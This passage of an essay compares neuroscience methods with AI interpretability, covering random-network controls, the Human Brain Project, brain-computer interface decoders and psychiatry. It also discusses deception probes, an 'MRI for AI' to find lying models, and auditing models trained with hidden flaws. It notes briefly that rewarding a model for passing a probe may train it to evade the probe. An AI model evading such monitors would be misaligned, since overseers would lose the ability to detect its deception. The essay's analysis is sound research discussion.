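Even when a brain response is real, researchers can misinterpret it. If a certain region becomes active when volunteers see frightening pictures, researchers learn something about what happens in the brain during fear. In reverse inference, they see the region active and conclude that the person is afraid. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2006 paper on this problem by Russell Poldrack, who later helped to lead the 70-team study.

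The conclusion fails because most brain regions take part in many mental processes. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are scanned, 200 of them frightened, and the region is active in 80% of the frightened people and 40% of the others. It is then active in 160 frightened people and 320 others, so only a third of the people with activity in the region are afraid.

Interpretability researchers reason the same way when they name a feature after the inputs that activate it and then use the name to explain a new case. A "deception" feature might be active in 95% of a model's deceptive answers and 2% of its honest ones, perhaps because some honest answers discuss lying. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about 21 in 1,000 will activate the feature, and about 20 of those will be honest. Researchers can get better evidence by subtracting the feature and checking whether the answer changes,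 which is rarely possible in a human brain. But this only shows whether the feature affected the answer, and a feature for discussing lies would also affect an honest answer about lying.

### What MRI delivers in medicine

Doctors routinely use MRI, mostly in its anatomical form, to find tumours, strokes, torn ligaments and the damage left by multiple sclerosis. Before some brain operations, surgeons also use functional scans to locate areas that the patient needs for speech or movement. These uses succeed because the abnormality is often large enough to see in one patient, and because doctors can check their reading of a scan against the tissue that a surgeon removes, which has taught them over the years what a tumour looks like on a scan.

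Psychiatrists have no comparable scan for diagnosing mental illness. Marek and colleagues write that MRI has transformed knowledge of which brain structures support which abilities, but that mental health care has yet to see similar advances.

The phrase "MRI for AI" is appealing because people associate MRI with finding tumours. Amodei wants a scan that finds tendencies to lie or to seek power, which are closer to personality traits than to tumours. To learn how to read it, researchers would need models that they already know to lie, which would serve the same purpose as the surgeon's tissue sample.

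### Random networks as dead salmon

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control, like the salmon. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models, after replacing the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

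They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automatic test. A language model reads some text that activates a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about money". It is then given passages with some words highlighted and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those words. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test can give low scores, though. They fell almost to 0.5 when the team fed a network fresh random numbers in place of each word.

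Unlike the salmon's voxels, the random networks' features are not noise. Many of them respond to a single word, because a random network scrambles its input consistently and the same word produces similar activations each time. "Responds to the word *bank*" can therefore be an accurate explanation of a feature, but a high score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

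Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the first word, and so on. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In random networks it tended to stay lower. The team recommends such measures and routine comparisons against random networks.

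Probes can fail the same test. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose training a probe on the real network and on B random versions of it, and then computing

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random versions matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

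They tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google, with a probe for whether a film review is positive. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random versions at any layer. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and random layers preserve those differences. A probe for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, a probe for the latitude and longitude of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the input to the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the model had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

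### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error over those questions.

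The earlier toy car detector, for example, gave 5 for an ordinary car and 2 with the wheels switched off. The explanation "only the windows matter" predicts 2 both times. It is wrong by 3 in the first case and right in the second, so its average error is 1.5, while the full formula's is 0. A researcher who tested only the second case could not tell this explanation apart from the full formula.

Researchers would also report how much the explanation changes with different data or random starting points, and whether other explanations fit equally well, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. They exempt exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. They concede that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though readers would at least see the choice. They reply to those who would judge a method simply by its usefulness that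 a test of usefulness without a control can also produce false findings.

Controls are easier to run in interpretability than in neuroscience. No neuroscientist can scramble the connections in a volunteer's brain while leaving everything else in place, and a dead salmon is a poor substitute, partly because it doesn't breathe. Interpretability researchers can make a random network in moments. Comparing a trained network with twenty random ones can give a p-value as low as 0.048, and some other controls, such as shuffling the probe's labels, don't require a new network. Errors can therefore come to light much sooner. The salmon study appeared 19 years after the discovery behind fMRI, whereas Anthropic researchers compared sparse autoencoders on trained and random networks as early as 2023. They used a single-layer model, and the automatic scores differed between the two. Two years later, Heap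 and colleagues found that such scores failed to separate trained from random networks in larger models.

However, an easy control helps only if researchers use it. In 2018, researchers showed that a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image could produce plausible pictures even from randomised networks. Seven years later, Heap and colleagues were still asking for comparisons with randomised networks to become routine, much as Bennett's team had urged researchers to use corrections already in their software.

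Comparison with random networks also fails to catch some errors. A probe for cars that actually detects roads will pass this test if training has taught the network to recognise roads. To catch that mistake, a researcher has to think of testing the probe on cars without roads.

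## The Human Brain Project

Connectomes and brain scans each show the brain at one level of detail. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to combine all the levels in one computer simulation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reports that Markram told a TED conference in July 2009 that he could simulate the human brain "within 10 years" and would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that in other talks and articles he suggested the simulation would speed up drug discovery, replace some animal experiments and help to explain disorders such as Alzheimer's disease.

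In January 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The grant proposal set a more cautious goal than the talk had. It aimed to create a computing infrastructure for brain research that would only "ultimately" emulate what the brain can compute (quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024).

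The project ended in September 2023 after receiving €607 million, about three-fifths of the planned €1 billion. The EU paid €406 million of this, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Pipa and colleagues attribute the full €607 million to the EU, but that figure includes partner contributions, according to the Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023). Research Professional News reported in 2015 that the EU was giving less than planned and that national agencies were reluctant to become partners.

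### Filling in what nobody had measured

Markram knew that his team could not measure every neuron and synapse in a piece of cortex, but he thought brain tissue was orderly enough that they did not need to. They could measure a sample of neurons, work out the rules behind their arrangement and connections, and use software to fill in the rest. They would then simulate the result, compare it with experiments they had not used to build it, correct the errors and move on to a larger piece. If the parts were accurate, Markram expected the brain's functions to emerge by themselves. Researchers could then alter the parts as a disease does and observe the effects. He began with rats in the Blue Brain Project, which EPFL and IBM launched in July 2005. Markram (2006) already expected faster computers to make it feasible to simulate brain regions and eventually the whole brain.

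Ten years after the launch, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) published the main result in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They had rebuilt 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that processes touch from a young rat's hind leg, in five steps:

1. They recorded more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and traced the full shapes of 1,009 of them. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, or 207 when they also counted electrical behaviour.
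2. They placed about 31,000 neurons in a virtual block of tissue, at the densities they had measured. Each traced shape therefore had to serve for about 30 neurons, with small random variations.
3. Their software found over 600 million places where the branches of two neurons touched. Using five rules drawn from real tissue, it discarded all but 37 million, which became the synapses.
4. They gave each neuron its electrical properties, and each synapse a strength and timing, which they mostly had to estimate from recordings of a few kinds of connection.
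5. They ran the simulation on a supercomputer, which solved billions of equations for every 25 millionths of a second, according to EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015).

At first the simulated neurons fired in synchronised bursts, as in sleep. When the team lowered the calcium around them to the level found in awake animals, the neurons fired irregularly, as they do in an awake brain. New experiments on brain slices confirmed this effect. The reconstruction also implied that a dozen earlier studies had underestimated how densely neurons are packed, and new measurements confirmed this. The team had not adjusted any settings to obtain these results.

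However, the simulated tissue could not learn, because the team left out plasticity, the process by which synapses change with experience. They also left out neuromodulation (the chemical signals that caused trouble in the worm), blood vessels and all brain cells other than neurons. The simulation also performed no task. Real tissue of this kind helps a rat feel its leg, but the simulated tissue was not connected to a leg or to other brain regions.

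Eve Marder, a biologist at Brandeis University, foresaw this problem when she heard Markram speak in 2012. A small column of cortex never works alone, so nobody could say what output a correct model of one should produce. In *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, Marder (2021) calls the belief that a realistic enough model would automatically work "magical thinking". She also objected to Markram's plan to build neurons from average measurements. In an invented example, a neuron works only if the strengths of two of its ion channels multiply to 4. Neurons with strengths of 1 and 4 or 4 and 1 both work, but a neuron with their average strengths, 2.5 and 2.5, doesn't, because these multiply to 6.25. Markram and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the reconstruction with data from different animals, and their main findings held up.

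The main funding for this research came from EPFL and the ETH Domain, the group of Swiss federal technology institutes that includes EPFL. The EU grant for the Human Brain Project provided additional support.

### The revolt of 2014

Markram and two other scientists formed the project's executive committee. In 2014 they cut much of its cognitive neuroscience (the study of abilities such as memory and language), and a network of 18 laboratories left the project. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission an open letter criticising the project's management and scientific direction. The letter soon had over 800 signatures, and the signatories threatened a boycott.

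The project's board asked a committee of 27 scientists to mediate. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. According to Scientific American, the committee found in its March 2015 report that Markram and the two others controlled how the money was shared among 112 institutions, and that their own projects had benefited. Markram also belonged to every advisory board while reporting to those same boards. The committee criticised the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. It asked the project to set a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available and to bring back cognitive neuroscience. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the committee also wanted the leaders to divide the planned simulation into smaller pieces.

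On 26 February 2015, before the report appeared, the board voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). A governing board of 22 members took over the committee's decisions. In slides for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) listed the critics' complaints under two headings, governance and "cognitive architecture", neither of which covers the promise of a simulated brain.

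The scientific goals also changed. The leadership moved from Lausanne to the Jülich research centre in Germany, and the project concentrated on tools and databases for other scientists. Its modellers shifted from rebuilding single neurons towards equations for the average activity of large groups of them. By the end, the project's scientists had rejected the original idea. In a joint paper that Frégnac (2023) quotes in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, they wrote that nobody can make a complete digital copy of the brain, and that such a copy would have no obvious practical use.

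### What the project left behind

The best-known result is the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas, which researchers compiled largely from thin slices of postmortem brains. Its more than 200 maps of brain areas are probabilistic because the borders of an area differ from person to person. Scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the front of the brain. The atlas is part of EBRAINS, an online platform with over 1,000 datasets, 250 models and software for running simulations. In January 2024 the Commission launched a €38 million project to develop EBRAINS until 2026.

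The project came closest to practical control in epilepsy. Some patients need surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start, which can be hard to find. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues build a simplified model of each patient's brain from scans and use it to estimate where the seizures begin. A French trial with 356 patients is testing whether this makes surgery more successful, and its results were still pending in mid-2024. The work is only partly due to the project, because the idea for the modelling software dates from 2008, before the project began.

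Pipa and colleagues judge the project's ten years very favourably. They count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and consider the simulation work one of the most successful parts of the project. They concede that the AI research was fragmented, that few people used an early platform for sharing patients' data, and that scientists still do not fully understand the human brain. Their praise deserves some caution, because they wrote for the body that funded the project.

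Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the project's early phase, acknowledges its atlases and simulations but finds the results disappointing given the money spent. He told Scientific American, "I don’t see the brain; I see bits of the brain," and thinks the main ideas of brain science have hardly changed.

Defenders of the project have several good replies. The project delivered the infrastructure promised in its grant proposal. It was also always broader than Markram's simulation. Alain Destexhe, a member of the project, recalls in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that it absorbed a separate group of European laboratories building brain-inspired computer chips, and that this research continued almost unchanged. John Ngai, who directs the large American brain initiative, argues that collecting data first is reasonable when nobody knows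 the steps towards a major goal. Marder, despite her objections, credits Markram with forcing neuroscientists to debate what would count as success in understanding the brain.

These replies justify much of the spending, but they do not show that the forecast was sound. The forecast may have been necessary to win the money. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubts that the EU would have funded it without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

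### A bad bet, bad management or a bad forecast

Poor management damaged the Human Brain Project, but it doesn't explain why there is no simulated human brain. Blue Brain was a separate project with its own Swiss funding, and its researchers continued to reconstruct rat cortex long after the dispute. A larger successor to their 2015 model, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. Blue Brain announced in 2024 that it would close at the end of that year.

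This later work also exposed weaknesses in the bet. Researchers could infer the connections of one major class of inhibitory neurons from the neurons' shapes and positions, but two other classes connect more selectively. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes simulations of an updated model of 211,712 neurons that still lacked most of their synapses, because these come from regions outside the model. Researchers had to feed random input into every neuron to make the simulated tissue behave as it does in a living animal.

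Markram's approach might have worked in principle. Shiu and colleagues' fly simulation was much cruder and still made good predictions, because the team knew which movement the sugar-sensing neurons should trigger and could check for it. Markram had no comparable behaviour against which to check his far more detailed simulation. Frégnac leaves open whether reconstruction is a slow route to understanding the brain or a dead end.

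The second flagship, which developed uses for graphene, offers a rough comparison. It had the same sponsor and planned budget, and according to its final report it delivered 60 to 70% of the applications it had promised. Its management was much less centralised, but its goal was also easier, since engineers already knew the material and only had to find ways to use it. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from management.

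The forecast of a full simulation within ten years was a separate fault, and it made the other two harder to correct because nobody had to name an interim result that would show the plan was failing. Frégnac writes that most participants never expected the forecast to come true. Christoph Ebell, who became executive director after the dispute, described how scientists and officials kept making the proposal more exciting and then repeated one another's promises.

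### How to test a forecast before its deadline

It would have helped to calculate, as early as October 2015, how quickly the models had to grow. Going from 31,000 neurons to 86 billion by September 2023 required a 2.8-million-fold increase, which is about 21 doublings in eight years, or one every four and a half months. The successor model was only seven doublings larger than the 31,000-neuron model.

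A simulation with 86 billion neurons might have explained nothing even if it had been finished on schedule, so a forecast also needs to include a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Markram's team could have promised, for example, to predict how a certain drug would change a rat's sense of touch before anyone ran the experiment. The project did have 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine of them. But most of those nine counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it, and a database can be widely used even if the brain is still poorly understood.

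The Commission often replaced its reviewers, and the project revised many of its objectives, so nobody applied the same criteria from start to finish. Frégnac recommends that the same experts follow such a project throughout. Pipa and colleagues regard the freedom to revise goals as a strength, which it is in a fast-moving field. Reviewers can allow revisions and still score the abandoned goals alongside the new ones. They could also ask participants anonymously how likely they think the project is to fulfil its headline promise, which would have been revealing in this case.

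Interpretability researchers are unlikely to repeat the management fault in the same form, because their programmes are smaller and no single committee distributes most of the money. They could still repeat the bad bet, since the hope that a long enough list of features will add up to an understanding of a model resembles Markram's hope that enough accurate neurons would add up to a working brain. But they can usually test an approach within months, and some teams have already publicly changed theirs.

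Of the Human Brain Project's faults, interpretability research is most likely to repeat the untestable forecast. In 2025, Amodei bet that a working "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, so nobody could call the bet wrong before 2035. He named the problems that the scan should find, such as a tendency to lie, but not how many it should find or how many false alarms would be acceptable. Counting features can't replace those figures, just as counting simulated neurons didn't measure understanding. A company could make the forecast testable by training 20 models with hidden flaws and 20 without, giving all 40 to auditors who don't know which are which, and publishing in advance the scores it expects each year. If the company predicted that the auditors would find 15 of the flawed models in the first year and they found 8, everyone would know that the plan was behind schedule.

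## Brain-computer interfaces, where control came without a full explanation

A brain-computer interface lets a person operate a device with signals from the brain. Its builders only need to work out what the user is trying to do, rather than simulate a brain as Markram hoped to, and a tiny sample of neurons can be enough. Paralysed people have used such interfaces to type, move a robotic arm and hold conversations, although neuroscientists still disagree about what the recorded neurons contribute to movement.

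### How a decoder turns spikes into movement

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. To record spikes, a surgeon inserts a small grid of electrodes into the motor cortex, a region at the brain's surface that helps control movement. A common grid has 64 electrodes on a square 3.2 millimetres wide. Each electrode reaches 1.5 millimetres into the tissue and picks up spikes from one or a few neurons. A computer counts the spikes on each electrode, often in 20-millisecond steps, and passes the counts to the decoder, a program that infers the intended movement or word from recorded brain activity.

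Engineers fit the decoder to examples where they know what the user intended. They show a target on a screen, ask the user to try to move towards it, and record the firing rates. After enough targets, they can calculate which movement best matches a new set of rates. The user then steers a cursor using the decoder, sees where it goes and corrects its course.

One of the first decoders was the population vector, which Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published in 1986. It grew out of experiments on monkeys, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes. A monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it while the researchers recorded single neurons in its motor cortex. Of the neurons that were active during these movements, about 75% changed their firing rate in an orderly way with the direction. Each fired fastest for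 one preferred direction and more slowly the further the movement turned away from it. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the curve as

firing rate = b + k cos(θ − θₚ)

Here b is the neuron's average rate, k is the extra firing in its preferred direction θₚ, and θ is the direction of the movement. One neuron can't reveal the direction, because it fires equally fast for movements on either side of θₚ. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined many neurons:

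P = (r₁ − b₁)c₁ + (r₂ − b₂)c₂ + (r₃ − b₃)c₃ + …

For each neuron, r is its current firing rate and c is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction. The sum P points in the estimated direction of movement.

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down. Each has an average rate of 20 spikes per second and a k of 10. The user wants to move to the right and up, at 37 degrees above the horizontal, so the neurons fire at 28, 26, 12 and 14 spikes per second. The "right" neuron is 8 above its average and adds 8 to the rightward part of P. The "left" neuron is 8 below its average, which adds another 8 to the rightward part. The other two neurons each add 6 to the upward part. P therefore points 16 to the right and 12 up, at the intended angle of 37 degrees.

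### From a cursor to conversation

In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported early results from BrainGate, a long-running American trial. A 25-year-old man with a spinal cord injury used his brain signals to move a cursor and make a robotic arm perform elementary movements. *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues, 2012) described two people paralysed by strokes who steered robotic arms in three dimensions. According to Brown University (2012), they reached for foam targets on flexible supports. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that one of them, a 58-year-old woman, touched the target in 76% of attempts and grasped it in 47%. The other, a 66-year-old man, touched it in 96% and grasped it in 62%. The woman also used the arm to drink coffee in four of six attempts,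 more than five years after her operation.

*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017) reports that a woman with ALS, which progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, used a cursor to type 24.4 correct characters a minute (about five words). In 2021 Frank Willett and colleagues asked a paralysed man to try to write letters by hand and decoded each one from activity in his motor cortex, which raised the record to 18 words a minute.

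Speech is faster still. A speech decoder estimates, every 80 milliseconds, how likely the user is to be attempting each of the 39 phonemes (the basic sounds) of American English. A language model then searches for the most likely sentence. If the phonemes fit "a cup of tea" and "a cup of key" equally well, the language model favours the first. Engineers score the result with

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / (words the user intended)

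One wrong and one missing word in a ten-word sentence make an error rate of 20%.

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS whom listeners could no longer understand. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, and then Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, did the same for a man with ALS. In between, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked people to imagine speaking without trying to move their mouths. These are the results for prompted sentences with a vocabulary of 125,000 words:

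| Work | What the user did | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Tried to speak aloud | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Tried to speak aloud | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues, 2025 | Imagined speaking (two people) | – | 26 to 54% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Tried to speak aloud | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Mouthed the words silently | 49.7 | 3.5% |

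Another team reached a median of 78 words a minute in 2023, with an error rate of about 25% and a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

Better software accounts for only part of the fall in errors after 2023. The man spoke at half the woman's speed and had twice as many electrodes in useful places. Willett and colleagues had found that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the error rate by about 0.57, which would have lowered an error rate of 23.8% to roughly 14%.

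The best evidence that the interface is useful comes from the man's daily life. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of the sentences as entirely correct as first decoded and corrected another 13%, while 26% were mostly correct. Conversation is therefore still harder to decode than prompted sentences. These results also come from only one person, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him to a cart of computers by wires that pass through his skin. Companies are working on implants without such wires. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had spoken with her grandchildren by phone, using her own words.

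### Two views of the motor cortex

Georgopoulos's tuning curves suggest that motor cortex neurons encode features of movement, such as direction. On a rival view, the motor cortex works more like a pattern generator. Its activity at one moment largely determines its activity at the next, and the muscles respond to the unfolding pattern. A neuron's link to direction could then be a by-product, like the link between some of the microprocessor's transistors and a pixel's brightness. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) supports the second view. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), Chirimuuta describes the question as unresolved and notes that some researchers doubt these neurons represent anything.

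Part of the dispute is about what the motor cortex does before a movement. When a monkey knows where to reach but must wait for a signal, its motor cortex is already active while its arm stays still. In a simplified example, a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, A + B. During the wait, A rises by 5 and B falls by 5. The sum stays the same, so the arm doesn't move, but the difference A − B rises by 10, and a decoder could use that change to predict the reach.

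Kaufman and colleagues argued that preparatory activity cancels out in this way. The commentary *Cortical activity in the null space* points out that Georgopoulos and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion from a similar task. Their population vector already pointed towards the coming movement during the wait, so some of the activity did not cancel. The commentary suggests that gaze may explain the difference, because gaze direction affects neurons in the motor cortex. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre, while Georgopoulos's could look around.

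Engineers did not have to settle this question, because a decoder works as long as different intended movements reliably correspond to different patterns of neural activity, which both views predict.

### Why a wrong model was good enough

Chirimuuta points out that engineers used the population vector for almost thirty years, although it rests on two assumptions that researchers now think are false. One is that a typical neuron follows the cosine curve. The other is that the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle.

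The four-neuron example shows why the second mistake did so little harm. Suppose a fifth neuron also prefers right. When the user aims at 37 degrees, P now points 24 to the right and 12 up, so the cursor moves at only 27 degrees. The user sees it heading too low and aims higher. Aiming at about 48 degrees makes the cursor move at 37, and with practice this adjustment can become automatic. When researchers apply the same decoder to old recordings, the bias is obvious because no user is there to adjust for it.

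Later decoders relied on theory even less. From 2006 engineers used the Kalman filter, which combines each noisy reading with a prediction from the movement so far:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

If the cursor has been moving at 10 centimetres per second, a reading suggests 4, and the gain is 0.25, the filter's new estimate is 8.5, so one bad reading can't jerk the cursor off course. The filter still assumed a linear relation between firing rates and movement. In 2012 Krishna Shenoy's group at Stanford replaced it with an artificial neural network trained to convert firing rates into movement, without any assumption about what the neurons encode. Users reached their targets faster with the network, but its builders could no longer explain how it worked. Chirimuuta concludes that researchers in this field have traded understanding for predictive accuracy.

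Engineers could work without a full explanation because they could measure success. A cursor either reaches the target or misses it, and engineers can time every attempt, so they find out within a session whether a new decoder is better. When a decoder produces sentences, the user can tell them whether each one is right because he knows what he meant to say. The man in Card and colleagues' studies marked sentences as correct, and the team trained later decoders on those sentences.

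The user's adaptation matters less for speech than for controlling a cursor, because a speaker has little chance to adjust a word while the computer is decoding it. The software therefore has to do most of the adapting for speech.

### How much the engineers did understand

The engineers knew from decades of basic research that firing rates carry information about movement and that the motor cortex was a good place to record them, so "control without understanding" is an exaggeration. Speech teams also knew from linguistics that a few dozen phonemes are enough to build any English word.

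Decoding showed that some of the inherited knowledge was wrong. Willett and colleagues placed two of their four grids in Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech. From a second of activity in the neighbouring area 6v, they could identify with 94% accuracy which of 50 words the woman was attempting, compared with less than 12% from Broca's area. Card and colleagues then put all four grids in the strip of cortex that includes 6v, using MRI scans of their participant's brain to choose the locations. The decoder also helped the Stanford team discover that the sounds most alike in the woman's neural activity tended to be those that people form with similar mouth movements, a pattern that had survived years of paralysis.

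Without a theory of how firing rates relate to words, researchers have to keep retraining the decoder as that relation changes over time. On each test day, Willett and colleagues' participant first attempted 260 to 480 sentences for retraining, and collecting the data and training the decoder took 140 minutes on average. When the team tested the decoder on sentences recorded closer in time to the training data, the error rate fell from 17.4% to 11.8%. By 2026, Card and colleagues' software was retraining the decoder in the background. It used about two-thirds of the new sentences for training and the rest for testing, and kept an update only if the test results improved. The man using it therefore needed at most 20 practice sentences a day.

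Electrodes on the brain's surface drift less. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that they register the combined activity of many neurons, so the loss of a few should matter less. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* cites a man with ALS who used such electrodes for three months without recalibration, but the decoder only had to recognise six commands. Each new patient also has to supply training data, and Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* (2026) describes this as a major barrier to wider use. If engineers knew which parts of the neural code are the same in every brain, they might need much less data from each patient.

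A larger qualification is that these devices let the user control a cursor, an arm or a synthetic voice, but don't let anyone control the user's brain. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech decoders only read from the brain. Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, sends current into it. The success of brain-computer interfaces is therefore weak evidence that people can change a mind, or a model, without understanding it.

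With that limit, the field took 20 years to get from the population vector to a person moving a cursor, and almost 20 more to get to a person holding conversations at home. Much of the delay came from working with living patients, which interpretability researchers don't have to do. Regulators' rules didn't allow the man's carers to connect the device without a researcher until 281 days after his operation. Once they could, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day.

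### Decoders and probes

Researchers build a probe for a language model in much the same way as a decoder, and either can predict well from information the system does not use. In the two-neuron example, A − B predicts the coming reach perfectly, although the muscle responds only to A + B. That doesn't matter to a patient who wants to move a cursor, but a researcher who wants to know why a model gave an answer also has to intervene on the model. In the example, raising A by 5 and lowering B by 5 would leave the arm still, which would show that the difference does not drive the muscle.

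Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, studied a speech decoder using recordings from a person who spoke, mimed and imagined the same sentences. While the network processed an imagined sentence, they replaced some of its activations with those from the spoken version, and the decoded speech improved. Replacing a whole layer proves little, because the later layers receive nothing else and must produce exactly what they produced for the spoken sentence. Copying only the most influential of a layer's 64 channels helped more than copying the same number at random, which is more informative. These results are evidence about how the decoder works, and the brain may use the information differently.

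Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance in all three people tested. The neural activity for inner speech looked like a weaker version of that for attempted speech, apart from a separate signal for the intention to move. The team retrained the decoder with recordings of inner speech labelled as silence. In tests on recorded data, it then ignored inner speech almost completely and decoded attempted speech as well as before. The same problem affects deception probes, which might respond to honest text about lying. Adding such text to their training data, labelled as honest, could help.

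But researchers can add examples only if they know the right labels. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise during the count, as expected. When they thought freely about a question such as their favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the decoded sentences because they couldn't tell whether the words matched the thoughts. Similarly, researchers who train a probe on models instructed to lie can't tell whether the probe is right when it flags a model that nobody told to lie.

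People using a decoder also want it to work, so they adjust their aim to help it. Nothing similar makes a language model easier for a probe to read, and rewarding the model for passing the probe's test may train it to evade the probe instead. Probes should do best where people can quickly check their alarms. For instance, if a probe flags a request for help with a cyberattack, a reviewer can read the request and tell within minutes whether the alarm was justified.

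## Psychiatry after decades of brain research

Psychiatrists often wait weeks to learn whether a treatment works, and they judge it mostly by what patients tell them, whereas engineers who build brain-computer interfaces learn within a session whether a change has helped. Since 1990, psychiatry has gained functional brain scans, cheap DNA sequencing and precise tools for studying single molecules. Yet psychiatrists still diagnose depression and schizophrenia by interview, and most of the drugs they prescribe act in the same ways as those of the 1950s. Researchers call this distance between discoveries and better care the translational gap.

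### Insel's verdict on $20 billion of research

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist, directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 2002 to 2015. A year or two after leaving, he told a journalist that the institute had published "lots of really cool papers" for about $20 billion but had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. The historian Anne Harrington quotes the remark in *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution* (2023) and concludes that the biological approach to psychiatry had largely stalled by then.

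Insel's own conclusion was milder. Undark's *Book Review* (2022) reports that he has no regrets about his funding decisions, which gave most of the $20 billion to neuroscience and genomics, though he is disappointed that they produced no biological test for depression. He told Lawrence Rubin in an interview that the United States has a crisis of care rather than of science, that NIMH probably needs more money, and that he expects the research to prove useful eventually. In NPR's *In 'Healing,' a doctor calls for an overhaul* (2022), he recalls that when he presented the institute's successes to patients' families in 2015, a man whose son had schizophrenia told him that their house was on fire and Insel was talking about "the chemistry of the paint".

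National suicide rates are a poor measure of brain research, because they also depend on poverty and on whether people can get treatment. Access to treatment depends partly on the supply of psychiatric beds, which discoveries about neurons would not have increased. In 2014 the country had 12.6 public psychiatric beds per 100,000 people, against an average of 71 in most developed countries.

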